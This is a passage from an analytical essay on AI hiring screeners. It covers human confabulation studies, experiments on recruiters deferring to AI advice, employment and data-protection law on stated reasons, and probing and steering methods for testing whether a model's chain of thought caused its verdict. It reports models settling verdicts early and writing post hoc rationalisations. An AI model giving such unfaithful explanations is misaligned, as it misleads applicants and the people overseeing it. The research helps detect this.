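*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study. It holds that the shoppers didn't know what caused their decision process, but weren't necessarily wrong about the process itself. That may defend introspection, but it does little for a rejected applicant, who needs to know the causes.

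The experiments on "choice blindness" provide firmer evidence. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had just turned down, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 such trials (13%). Counting every form of detection, including remarks in later interviews, raises the figure to at most 26%.

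In the other trials, people explained a choice they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which explanations were which found these as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some people cited features that only the face they had rejected had. The same laboratory later switched samples of jam and tea, and tasters detected no more than a third of the switches.

This is good evidence that people can rationalise fluently without realising it, but not that their reasons are usually false. Participants' explanations of choices they had really made may have been accurate, and a few participants described the face they had originally preferred even while holding the other one. Recruiters also, hopefully, think harder about a job application than these participants did about a stranger's face.

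The experiment most relevant to hiring has held up worst. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) had people evaluate male and female candidates for stereotypically male jobs such as police chief. The evaluators changed their view of what the job required, giving more weight to the qualifications the man happened to have, rather than rating his qualities more highly than the woman's. Those who shifted their criteria this way also thought of themselves as more objective. A recruiter who did the same would have a sincere, job-related reason for every choice, but would have formed it after making the choice.

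But the samples were small, and a much larger replication published in 2020 found nearly the opposite. Male evaluators favoured the female candidate. The candidate's gender had no overall effect on the criteria, although evaluators who considered themselves highly objective shifted them in favour of women. People who had taken part in similar studies were more likely to prefer the woman, so some may have guessed the purpose of the experiment and tried not to look sexist. Attitudes may also have changed in the fifteen years between the studies. The original finding is no longer good evidence that evaluators generally adjust their criteria to disadvantage women.

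### Whether software should meet a higher standard

So people do sometimes invent reasons in good faith, though these experiments can't show how often recruiters do. Demanding causally accurate reasons only from software could look like a double standard, and could even do harm. If a screening system treats applicants more fairly than the recruiters it replaces, and its explanations are no worse than theirs, banning it because of its explanations would leave applicants worse off.

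The main difference is what a tester can find out. Johansson and colleagues point out that the classic studies revealed mismatches between choices and reasons only in the behaviour of groups. In the stocking study, for example, position clearly influenced the shoppers as a group, but Nisbett and Wilson couldn't identify one shopper who would have chosen differently if the pairs had been in another order. To do that, they would have had to return the shopper to the moment before the decision, which is also impossible with a recruiter.

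A tester can do nearly the same with a screening system. Running Adeyemi's application a thousand times with the gap and a thousand times without it would measure the difference in rejection rates to within about 4.5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The employer must have kept the application, the prompt and the exact version of the model, or the tester will be examining a different system.

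Scale also matters, because a popular product that penalizes employment gaps affects applicants to every employer that uses it, not just those who reach one recruiter.

Together these differences justify asking for more evidence about a system's reasons than about a recruiter's, but not demanding perfect reasons, which people can't supply and software probably can't either. A vendor that could cheaply test whether its system's stated reasons produce its decisions, and chooses not to, has less of an excuse than a recruiter who has no way of testing her own.

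### When a person makes the final decision

Employers and vendors often answer criticism of screening software by saying that a person decides. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. If Adeyemi's application goes to a recruiter, the recruiter can read her résumé, see that the software's verdict is wrong, overrule it and give their own reasons. It would then matter much less whether the software's reasons had anything to do with its verdict.

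This works only if the recruiter's judgement is reasonably independent of the software's. Wilson and colleagues tested that with 528 people, recruited online, who completed 1,526 screening exercises covering 16 occupations. Participants had four minutes per exercise to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version, and other raters had judged their work histories to be about equally good. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who rejected the fifth had to pick two candidates from one racial group and one from the other, so the experimenters could measure which group people favoured.

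Participants did the first exercise alone and the other three with recommendations, but no reasons, from a simulated AI system. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, describes the recommendations as a column stating whether each candidate should be interviewed.

For high-status jobs, participants working alone favoured the White candidates 49% of the time. That figure rose to 90% when the simulated system recommended only the two White candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the other two. For low-status jobs, the figures were 41%, 85% and 14%. Milder biases, which the experimenters based on tests of real language models, produced smaller shifts, and participants' choices closely matched the system's rates. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor or unimportant changed their choices in some conditions.

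The experiment probably overstates how easily software can sway an experienced recruiter. The participants were members of the public, many with little hiring experience. The four main candidates were about equally good, so following the system never meant choosing someone clearly worse, and it isn't foolish to use a recommendation to break a tie. A recruiter might resist more when the advice is obviously wrong. But real shortlisting often involves candidates who are hard to separate, and a biased recommendation could do the most damage in those cases without anyone noticing.

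Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, found that adding reasons made matters slightly worse, though it might be expected to help because a recruiter can compare the reasons with what she knows. They had 752 people play hiring managers, study ten past decisions, and then predict whether each of 40 candidates should be hired. For the first 20 candidates, participants saw ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which stood for what a manager learns by meeting someone. The AI system never had this rating, and the experimenters told participants so.

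Participants made their own prediction first, then saw the system's recommendation and made a final one. They earned a small bonus for each correct answer. Some saw no reasoning, some saw brief reasoning and some saw longer reasoning.

When participants had the extra rating, they agreed with the system 77.3% of the time if they saw no reasoning, 81.3% if they saw the brief version and 81.7% if they saw the longer one. Reasoning also reduced the benefit they got from the rating. It improved their accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, but by 16.2 with the brief version and 15.0 with the longer one. (For the first 20 candidates, where people knew nothing that the system didn't, the extra trust did no harm and slightly improved their accuracy.)

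These effects are small, and people in every group still made good use of their own knowledge. The task was also artificial, and a known formula determined the correct answers. But the participants had committed to a prediction before they saw the recommendation, and they knew exactly what information the system lacked. A recruiter who finds the verdict and reasons at the top of an application when they first open it has neither advantage.

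Chen and colleagues had the raw reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, rewritten into a streamlined form for display, much as commercial products do. Participants therefore read text written after the model had reached its recommendation, so the text can't have caused it. The text still changed some of their decisions, which shows that an explanation that played no part in a model's recommendation can help to cause a recruiter's decision.

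Suppose the recruiter handling Adeyemi's application has spoken to her on the phone and found her impressive. The recruiter then reads the screener's output, "reject" and "limited leadership experience", has second thoughts and turns her down. If asked why, the recruiter will say that Adeyemi lacked leadership experience, and that will be her real reason. Neither she nor the screener will have mentioned the employment gap that led the screener to reject Adeyemi. Human review still gives Adeyemi some protection, because she could appeal to the recruiter with evidence of the shop job and might well succeed. But the recruiter might have dismissed the gap as irrelevant if she had known about its role, and the screener's explanation drew her attention to leadership experience instead.

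### When some groups get better explanations than others

Explanations can also differ between applicants who receive the same verdict. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models 80 pairs of prompts about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. The prompts in each pair described the same situation but differed in a detail such as the person's name. Every prompt stated the decision and asked the model only to explain it, so all the explanations were post hoc, and a comparison of verdicts would have found no difference between the groups.

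Veldanda reports statistically significant disparities on all eight measures of explanation quality, but these results mean very little. The tests used the absolute difference between two explanations, which is above zero whenever the texts differ at all. Comparing explanations for two differently named people from the *same* group would probably also have produced significant disparities.

The comparisons that recorded the direction of each difference are more informative, though their results are more modest. Explanations for women were 17 words longer on average than those for men and made more distinct points. Explanations for people with Muslim names made about one and a half fewer points than those for people with Christian names. Differences by race and age weren't significant. The religious comparison rests on only eight prompt templates, and with 25 comparisons, about one would probably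 look significant by chance. Veldanda also pooled the four domains, so the results may not hold for hiring alone.

If the pattern is real, it affects people's ability to contest a decision. A Muslim applicant who gets three reasons where a Christian applicant gets four or five has fewer claims to check and answer, and may find it harder to tell what would improve his next application. Veldanda told two models to ignore personal characteristics or to explain every decision in equal detail, but neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length and tone.

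Longer explanations help applicants only if the extra reasons helped produce the decision. A woman who receives two additional rationalisations has more to rebut and no better chance of changing the verdict. An employer could also make explanations equal in length and tone by sending every applicant the same vague, useless sentence. A better test of equal treatment than length or tone would be how often each group's stated reasons include the factors that decided the verdict.

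## What employment and data protection law require of stated reasons

In most of the United States, an employer can reject Ruth Adeyemi without telling her why, because federal employment law imposes no general duty to explain a rejection. Even a reason as brief as "limited leadership experience" may be more than she is entitled to. Reasons matter mainly if she sues, and how much they matter depends on the claim. Some rules depend on which factors led to the decision, some are satisfied by any lawful justification, and a few don't involve reasons at all.

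### How a false explanation becomes evidence

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to reject applicants because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Employers seldom admit to doing so. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court therefore set out a way to prove intentional discrimination indirectly:

1. The applicant shows that she belongs to a protected group and was qualified for an open job, and that the employer rejected her and kept looking for people with her qualifications.
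2. The employer produces evidence of a legitimate, non-discriminatory reason.
3. The applicant tries to show that this reason is a pretext, meaning a cover for discrimination.

The second step is easy for employers because, under *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), they don't have to persuade the court that the stated reason actually motivated the decision. They only have to give an adequate justification, and a language model can write one for almost any rejection.

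At the third step, it matters whether the stated reason was the actual reason for the decision. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), a company had fired Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, supposedly for keeping poor attendance records. Reeves produced evidence that his records were accurate, and a jury found that the company had fired him because of his age. An appeals court overturned the verdict for lack of further evidence of age discrimination. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with Reeves, holding that a jury that finds the employer's explanation false may infer discrimination from that finding combined with the evidence from the first step.

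The Supreme Court held in *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993) that a jury that disbelieves an employer's stated reason doesn't have to infer discrimination. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the Court added that an employer should win if the record conclusively shows some other, non-discriminatory reason for its decision.

This exception could hurt Adeyemi. Suppose her tests prove that leadership experience made no difference to the screener's verdict and that her fourteen-month employment gap decided it. She has shown that the stated reason was false, but she has also given the employer a true reason that isn't a protected characteristic. The Court held in *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993) that acting on a factor that merely correlates with age is not the same as acting on age. Her claim of intentional discrimination may now be weaker than before she ran the tests, unless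 the tests also show that her sex or ethnic origin affected the verdict.

If matched applications, which differ only in a protected characteristic, show that the characteristic changed the outcome, the applicant hardly needs to prove that the stated reason was false. The comparison applies the Supreme Court's usual test of causation, which closely resembles the definition of an operative factor. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Court described the test as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Title VII also makes an employer liable if a protected characteristic was one motivating factor among several, although the remedies are narrower if the employer would have made the same decision anyway.

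### Pretext when a model wrote the explanation

The Court's reasoning in *Reeves* relies on how people behave. An employer is in the best position to know why it rejected someone, so if it gives a false reason, it may well be hiding an unlawful one. A language model can give a false reason even when there is no unlawful one to hide, because it produces a plausible explanation every time.

Some invented numbers show how much this weakens the inference. Suppose discrimination affects 10% of rejections. Human managers give false reasons for 60% of those rejections and for 5% of the others. Then 57% of the rejections with false reasons involve discrimination, and a false reason is strong evidence. Now suppose a model gives false reasons for 60% of the discriminatory rejections and 50% of the rest. Only 12% of the rejections with false reasons involve discrimination, barely above the original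 10%. In general,

$$\frac{P(D \mid F)}{P(\text{not } D \mid F)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(F \mid D)}{P(F \mid \text{not } D)},$$

where $D$ is discrimination and $F$ is a false stated reason. The last fraction is 12 for the managers and 1.2 for the model.

Juries don't calculate like this, and a judge might reasonably refuse to let an employer benefit from having bought software that generates made-up reasons. But an employer could fairly argue that its screener's explanations are unreliable for every applicant. This defence would be embarrassing, particularly if the employer had been sending applicants those explanations.

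Many federal appeals courts also hold that a stated reason is a pretext only if the employer did not honestly believe it, so an employer can win even if its reason was wrong. That rule could protect an employer whose recruiter sincerely adopted the screener's reason. If the software rejected Adeyemi automatically, no one held a belief about her whose honesty a court could examine. The court could instead look at what the employer knew about the tool, or treat the explanation as the employer's own statement and ask only whether it was true, but no leading decision appears to have settled the question.

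In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer could be liable when a supervisor, out of hostility to an employee's military service, set out to get him dismissed and influenced an unbiased manager to dismiss him. A screener's verdict can influence a recruiter in much the same way. But the rule in *Staub* requires that the supervisor intended the harm, and a plaintiff would struggle to prove that about software.

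Plaintiffs also often cite an employer's changing explanations as a sign of pretext. A language model may give Adeyemi's leadership as the reason on one run and her technical skills on the next. This would look suspicious coming from a manager, but with a model it may be ordinary random variation. Even so, it suggests that at least one of the explanations is unreliable.

This evidence is hard to get. Daily Sabah's *Meta employees' lawsuit exposes difficulty proving AI bias in layoffs* reports on 26 people who claimed in 2026 that Meta had used AI tools to select them for redundancy in a way that penalised medical and family leave. Judge William Orrick refused to temporarily halt the dismissals, observing that the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened". He left open the possibility of reconsidering if they found evidence of how Meta had used AI. Rejected applicants have the same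 problem, although they are less likely than employees to have signed away their right to sue in court.

### Disparate impact and federal enforcement

Since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), applicants have been able to bring a disparate impact claim against a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The plaintiff must identify the practice and show the disparity it causes. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

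None of these steps requires the screener to give a reason. Title VII allows a plaintiff to challenge a decision-making process as a whole if its elements can't be separated for analysis, which helps the plaintiff when a model's score has no obvious parts. The employer may also be able to defend the score as a whole by showing that it predicts job performance.

The employment gap weakened Adeyemi's claim of intentional discrimination, but it could be the basis of this one. If the system penalises gaps, and women have more of them because of parental leave, the penalty may exclude women disproportionately. The employer would then have to defend the use of gaps, or of the score that incorporates them. An explanation that mentions only leadership would not help either side much.

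The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate impact claims. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump signed an order in April 2025 directing the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to drop disparate impact from civil rights enforcement. The EEOC has also deleted its guidance on assessing the adverse impact of hiring algorithms. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that the EEOC had told staff in an internal memo to close pending disparate impact complaints. But an executive order can't repeal Title VII, so applicants can still bring these claims themselves.

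### Mobley v. Workday after the June 2026 ruling

The best-known case over screening software is a private claim by Derek Mobley, an African American man over 40, who alleges that Workday's tools unlawfully rejected him for more than 100 jobs. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), the court let him proceed in July 2024 on the theory that Workday acts as an employer's agent when the employer delegates part of its hiring authority to the software. Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that the same order dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. The case therefore concerns whom the tools screened out, and Workday doesn't have to show that any stated reason was the real one. In 2025 the court allowed the age claims to proceed collectively.

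Judge Rita Lin's order of 22 June 2026 let most of the disputed claims continue. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, summarizes the order. The plaintiffs can sue under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act because they allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, can argue that these tools detect signs of illness, such as medical leave, and screen people out because of them. Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory about how Workday hires its own staff, but only because the plaintiffs had added them without permission.

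Workday says that its tools make no hiring decisions and that its customers keep full control. The June order doesn't determine whether that is true, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. But Lin held that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged Workday's "material participation" in discriminatory decisions, and that the company can be directly liable for its own part in them, whether or not its customers are liable. A vendor could therefore be liable in California even if the employer makes the final decision.

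According to ITPro, Hughes says that some rejections told her she didn't meet a job's minimum requirement when she did. That could be evidence of pretext in a claim of intentional discrimination against the employer. But a false reason in one letter adds little to a disparate impact claim, for which she needs evidence about how the tools treat people with disabilities.

### Eightfold and the right to see a report

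Two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, have sued Eightfold over its match scores. Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, filed in a California state court, accuses the company of breaking that federal law and two California laws. According to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026), the applicants mainly claim that Eightfold's scores and profiles are consumer reports, like the background checks that employers buy from other companies. By April 2026 the case was in federal court, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Eightfold denies the allegations.

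If the plaintiffs are right, an employer would need an applicant's permission before getting such a report, and would have to give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. She could then dispute any errors. Built In notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a similar view of algorithmic hiring scores in 2024, but the bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, so the plaintiffs must rely on the statute itself.

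If the applicants won, they would receive their data but not the reasons for their scores. Adeyemi might discover that the system had recorded a four-year gap instead of a fourteen-month one, and have it corrected. But she would have no right to learn how much the gap had lowered her score.

American lending law goes further. A lender that denies credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them, and under the official commentary, those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Giving a plausible reason that had no effect on the score would break that rule. No general federal rule gives job applicants the same protection.

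### European Union law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's introductory recitals give recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the employer relies on contract or consent, it must also let applicants obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

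Article 15 of the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether that meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result. The Court of Justice settled much of the argument in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result.

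Handing over the algorithm wouldn't be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. For Adeyemi, that means telling her whether she would have advanced without the gap, or with more leadership experience. Someone with access to the system can test whether those factors affected the decision. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see.

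This right applies only if the automated system made the decision. A recruiter's involvement could remove it, but only if the recruiter does more than sign off the result. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court held that a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a screener's score might be an automated decision if recruiters almost always follow it.

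Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. High-risk systems include those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The decision need only be based on the system's output, so the right can apply even if a recruiter makes the final decision. But the main elements are those of the employer's decision. If a recruiter rejected Adeyemi because she believed the screener's remark about leadership, then leadership was a main element, and it isn't clear that explaining the screener's "role" would require the employer to disclose the gap.

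Applicants may have to wait to use this right. The Act's duties on high-risk hiring systems, such as record-keeping, human oversight and telling applicants about the system, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter but depends on its definition of a high-risk system, so an applicant who relied on the article before that date would face a strong objection. The Act's ban on using AI to infer emotions in the workplace, which the European Commission reads as covering recruitment, has applied since February 2025.

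### California and Colorado from January 2027

From 1 January 2027, two American states will require employers to disclose more than federal law does. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares their rules.

California's privacy regulations will let people find out how an automated system processed their information to generate its output, what that output was and how the business used it. They cover only larger businesses and those that deal heavily in personal data, and only systems that substantially replace human decision-making. An employer therefore doesn't have to explain its screener under these regulations if a recruiter understands the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information and has authority to overrule it.

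Colorado's law covers more employers and more uses of AI. BCLP's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that the law has no general exemption for outputs that a person reviews. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an employer whose system materially influences a rejection must describe the decision and the system's role in it within thirty days. The applicant can then correct inaccurate personal data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision.

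The statute doesn't expressly entitle Adeyemi to the reasons for the verdict, but it requires that the person reconsidering her case have enough information to understand the principal factors that generated the verdict. Her right to correct data doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores. She could correct her employment dates, but "limited leadership experience" is probably an opinion.

Colorado's attorney general has considered going further. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would have required employers to be specific about the principal reasons for a rejection. In one of its examples, an employer rejects an applicant because of inferences about her socioeconomic status drawn from her employment history and location. The employer would have to disclose both the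 inferences and the data behind them. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) warned employers that they couldn't use a tool in Colorado if its vendor couldn't supply the principal reasons for an individual output.

The final rules, which the department adopted on 19 November, may differ from the August draft. A second draft in October changed what these disclosures must contain, according to National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026). Enforcement is also on hold. The AI developer xAI sued to block the state's earlier AI law, and the US Justice Department joined the case in support of xAI. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, until about 17 December, to seek an injunction against the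 new law. The attorney general can't enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. Applicants can't sue under the law.

### Which properties the rules require

None of these rules forbids pre-commitment or directly requires text dependence. A system could reach its verdict on Adeyemi before writing any reasons and still comply with all of them, as long as any explanation they require is accurate. The rules that concern operative factors require soundness and a limited completeness, which covers the principal factors but not every small influence. The table applies the four properties to each rule. The entries for Article 86 and California are the least certain because courts have had little or no chance to interpret those rules.

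| Rule | Reasons it requires | Properties a system would need |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, intentional discrimination | A lawful justification, which the applicant can attack as false | None in advance; soundness helps the employer withstand the attack |
| Title VII, disparate impact | None | None |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, if it applies | None; the applicant gets the report and can dispute its contents | None |
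| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Operative factors, for solely automated decisions | Soundness, and completeness for the principal factors |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the employer's decision | Probably soundness, and completeness for the main elements |
| California privacy regulations | How the system generated its output | Probably soundness, and completeness for the principal factors |
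| Colorado statute | The system's role, for the applicant; principal factors, for the human reviewer | Soundness and completeness for the principal factors, in what the reviewer receives |
| Colorado's August draft rules | Principal reasons, for the applicant | Soundness and completeness for the principal factors, in what the applicant receives |

Whether the verdict depended on the screener's chain of thought can still become a legal issue if an employer uses that text as an explanation. Suppose Adeyemi makes a request under Article 15 and the employer sends her the chain of thought as its account of how the system reached the verdict. That account is true only if the verdict depended on the text. The employer could avoid the problem by telling her which changes to her application would have altered the result, but it would have to test the system to identify them.

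## Testing whether the verdict was settled before the reasoning was written

If an employer sends Ruth Adeyemi the screener's chain of thought to explain her rejection, it is assuming that the model hadn't settled the verdict before it began to write. Testers can check this in three ways, each requiring more access than the last. If they can change the prompt, they can ask for the verdict without any reasoning. If they can also edit the model's unfinished reply, they can cut the reasoning short and force a verdict. If they have the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, they can look in its activations for the verdict before the model states it.

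### Asking for the verdict alone

The simplest test is to screen each application with and without reasoning and compare the verdicts. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, wrote a pair of prompts that could be used for this. Both include a job description and a résumé, but one allows only "Yes" or "No", and the other requires one or two sentences of reasoning first. With a reasoning model, the tester must also switch off any hidden reasoning. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) did this through the provider's settings when collecting one-word hiring verdicts from GPT-5 models.

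The tester should run both versions many times, because verdicts can vary between runs. If the screener rejects Adeyemi in 98 of 100 runs with reasoning and 97 of 100 without, it can evidently reach this verdict without writing the reasoning, and may well have settled it beforehand. If it rejects her in only 50 of the runs without reasoning, the written reasoning probably contributes to the verdict.

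If the runs with reasoning are split, say 55 to 45, the verdict can't have been settled in advance. The prompt is the same in every run, so the activations just before the first written word are also the same, apart from tiny numerical differences. Those activations can make rejection more likely, but which runs end in rejection depends on the words sampled afterwards.

The tester should compare verdicts application by application, because a system could advance 30% of applicants in both conditions but choose different people. Recording scores or probabilities also helps, because a yes-or-no verdict can hide a change in how the model rates an applicant.

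Asking for reasoning makes the prompt longer, and the extra length alone might affect the verdict. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, controls for this by comparing its 101-character instruction to reason step by step with a 107-character instruction that doesn't ask for reasoning. But the control instruction also tells the model to apply the criteria "uniformly", which could itself change some verdicts.

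Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with an ellipsis on the anachronism task and three other yes/no tasks, using only questions the models had answered correctly. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. The largest exception was Google's Gemma 2 9B, which changed 52% of its answers about whether statements on sport were plausible. So the models could usually reach the same answer without their reasoning, but this doesn't show that they had made no use of it.

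### Forcing a verdict partway through the reasoning

A tester who can interrupt the model can also find out when its verdict becomes stable. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this with three reasoning models on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They cut each chain of thought after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on. Each time they added a marker that ends the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", then recorded the model's answer and its confidence. If $p_i$ is the confidence after sentence $i$, the *commitment boundary* is the sentence that produces the largest rise:

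$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

Every chain of thought has a largest rise, however small, so this definition doesn't guarantee a sharp boundary. But in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Google's Gemma 4 model tended to reach the boundary after 13–23% of its reasoning, depending on the task, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43–68%. The text after the boundary often included doubts and rechecking, but the forced answer hardly changed, and corrupting numbers there did much less damage than corrupting them earlier.

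These results can't show how often models commit before they start to write, because Scalena and colleagues left those cases out. They dropped every chain of thought for a question that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and any in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. The remaining cases are good evidence that models often commit well before they stop writing. A hiring test should keep all the applications so that it doesn't exclude decisions made before the reasoning starts.

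The forcing phrase also interferes with the process by making the model answer when it might have kept deliberating. GPT-OSS 20B sometimes gave a forced answer with fairly high confidence, 0.69 on average in the mathematics problems, and later replaced it. If a tester stops the screener after two sentences about Adeyemi and gets "reject", the model would reject her if it had to answer then, but it might have advanced her if allowed to continue.

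### Reading the coming verdict from activations

Probes look for the verdict without making the model answer. Cox and colleagues used a simple kind, the *difference-of-means probe*. They took the activations at the last token before the reasoning (the colon in "Let's think step by step:") and averaged them separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and questions that it went on to answer "no". Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction in the space of activations:

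$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}.$$

A new question, with activations $\mathbf{x}$, gets a higher score the more closely $\mathbf{x}$ points along this direction:

$$s = \frac{\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{w}}{\|\mathbf{x}\| \, \|\mathbf{w}\|}.$$

For each task, they built the probe from 500 questions and tested it on 500 others. They measured its success by AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random question the model goes on to answer "yes" than to a random one it goes on to answer "no". An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The five models had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. Two were from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The table averages the results over the five models.

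| Task | Average AUC | Range of AUC | Average change in accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 0.988–1.000 | +1.2 points |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Judging statements about sport | 0.910 | 0.808–0.961 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 0.688–0.878 | +9.7 points |

Reasoning helped most on logical deduction, where the probes also had the most trouble predicting the answers, as one would expect if the models were working them out in the text. But reasoning helped almost as much on the sports questions, where the probes still predicted the answers well. Even with an AUC of 0.91, the reasoning could still change a fair number of answers.

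Cox and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model of the six. Its answers were considerably less predictable on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC still exceeded 0.9.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would use a software tool, such as a weather service, to handle a request. Before the first word of reasoning, their probes had AUCs above 0.9 for both models on both sets of test requests. Predictability dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was nearly perfect by the end. The probe's initial prediction matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. In the other cases, the model may have changed its decision, or the early prediction may have been wrong.

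How early a model settles on its answer seems to depend heavily on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. It compared a probe, forced answers, and a separate language model that read the reasoning so far and judged which answer, if any, it had reached. On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly need recall, the probe and the forced answers matched the final answer well before the text revealed it. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. On the much harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

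Boppana and colleagues also measured how differently the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy changed during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the mismatch was smaller on the hard questions but still present. If screening follows the same pattern, a model would settle obvious rejections early and work through close cases in writing. But deciding whether two years of leading a small team is enough experience is neither a recall question nor a science problem, so it is hard to know how far the pattern applies to screening.

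A failed probe is poor evidence that the model hasn't settled on an answer. Boppana and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes did little better than chance. They got their results with *attention probes*, which learn how much weight to give each token in the reasoning.

### Steering the model towards the other verdict

A probe might detect something that accompanies the verdict but has no effect on it. Steering tests for an effect by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations while the model writes:

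$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha \mathbf{w}.$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no".

This test needs a control because a large enough push in any direction can damage a model's ability to reason. A model that can no longer reason will guess, and on a balanced yes/no task guessing changes about half of the answers. Cox and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random directions at right angles to the probe's and of the same length. A shorter control would do less damage, so the probe's direction would seem to matter more merely because its push was bigger. The probe's direction flipped more answers than the control in all five instruction-tuned models. The difference was clearest in the largest Gemma and Qwen models, which withstood random pushes better.

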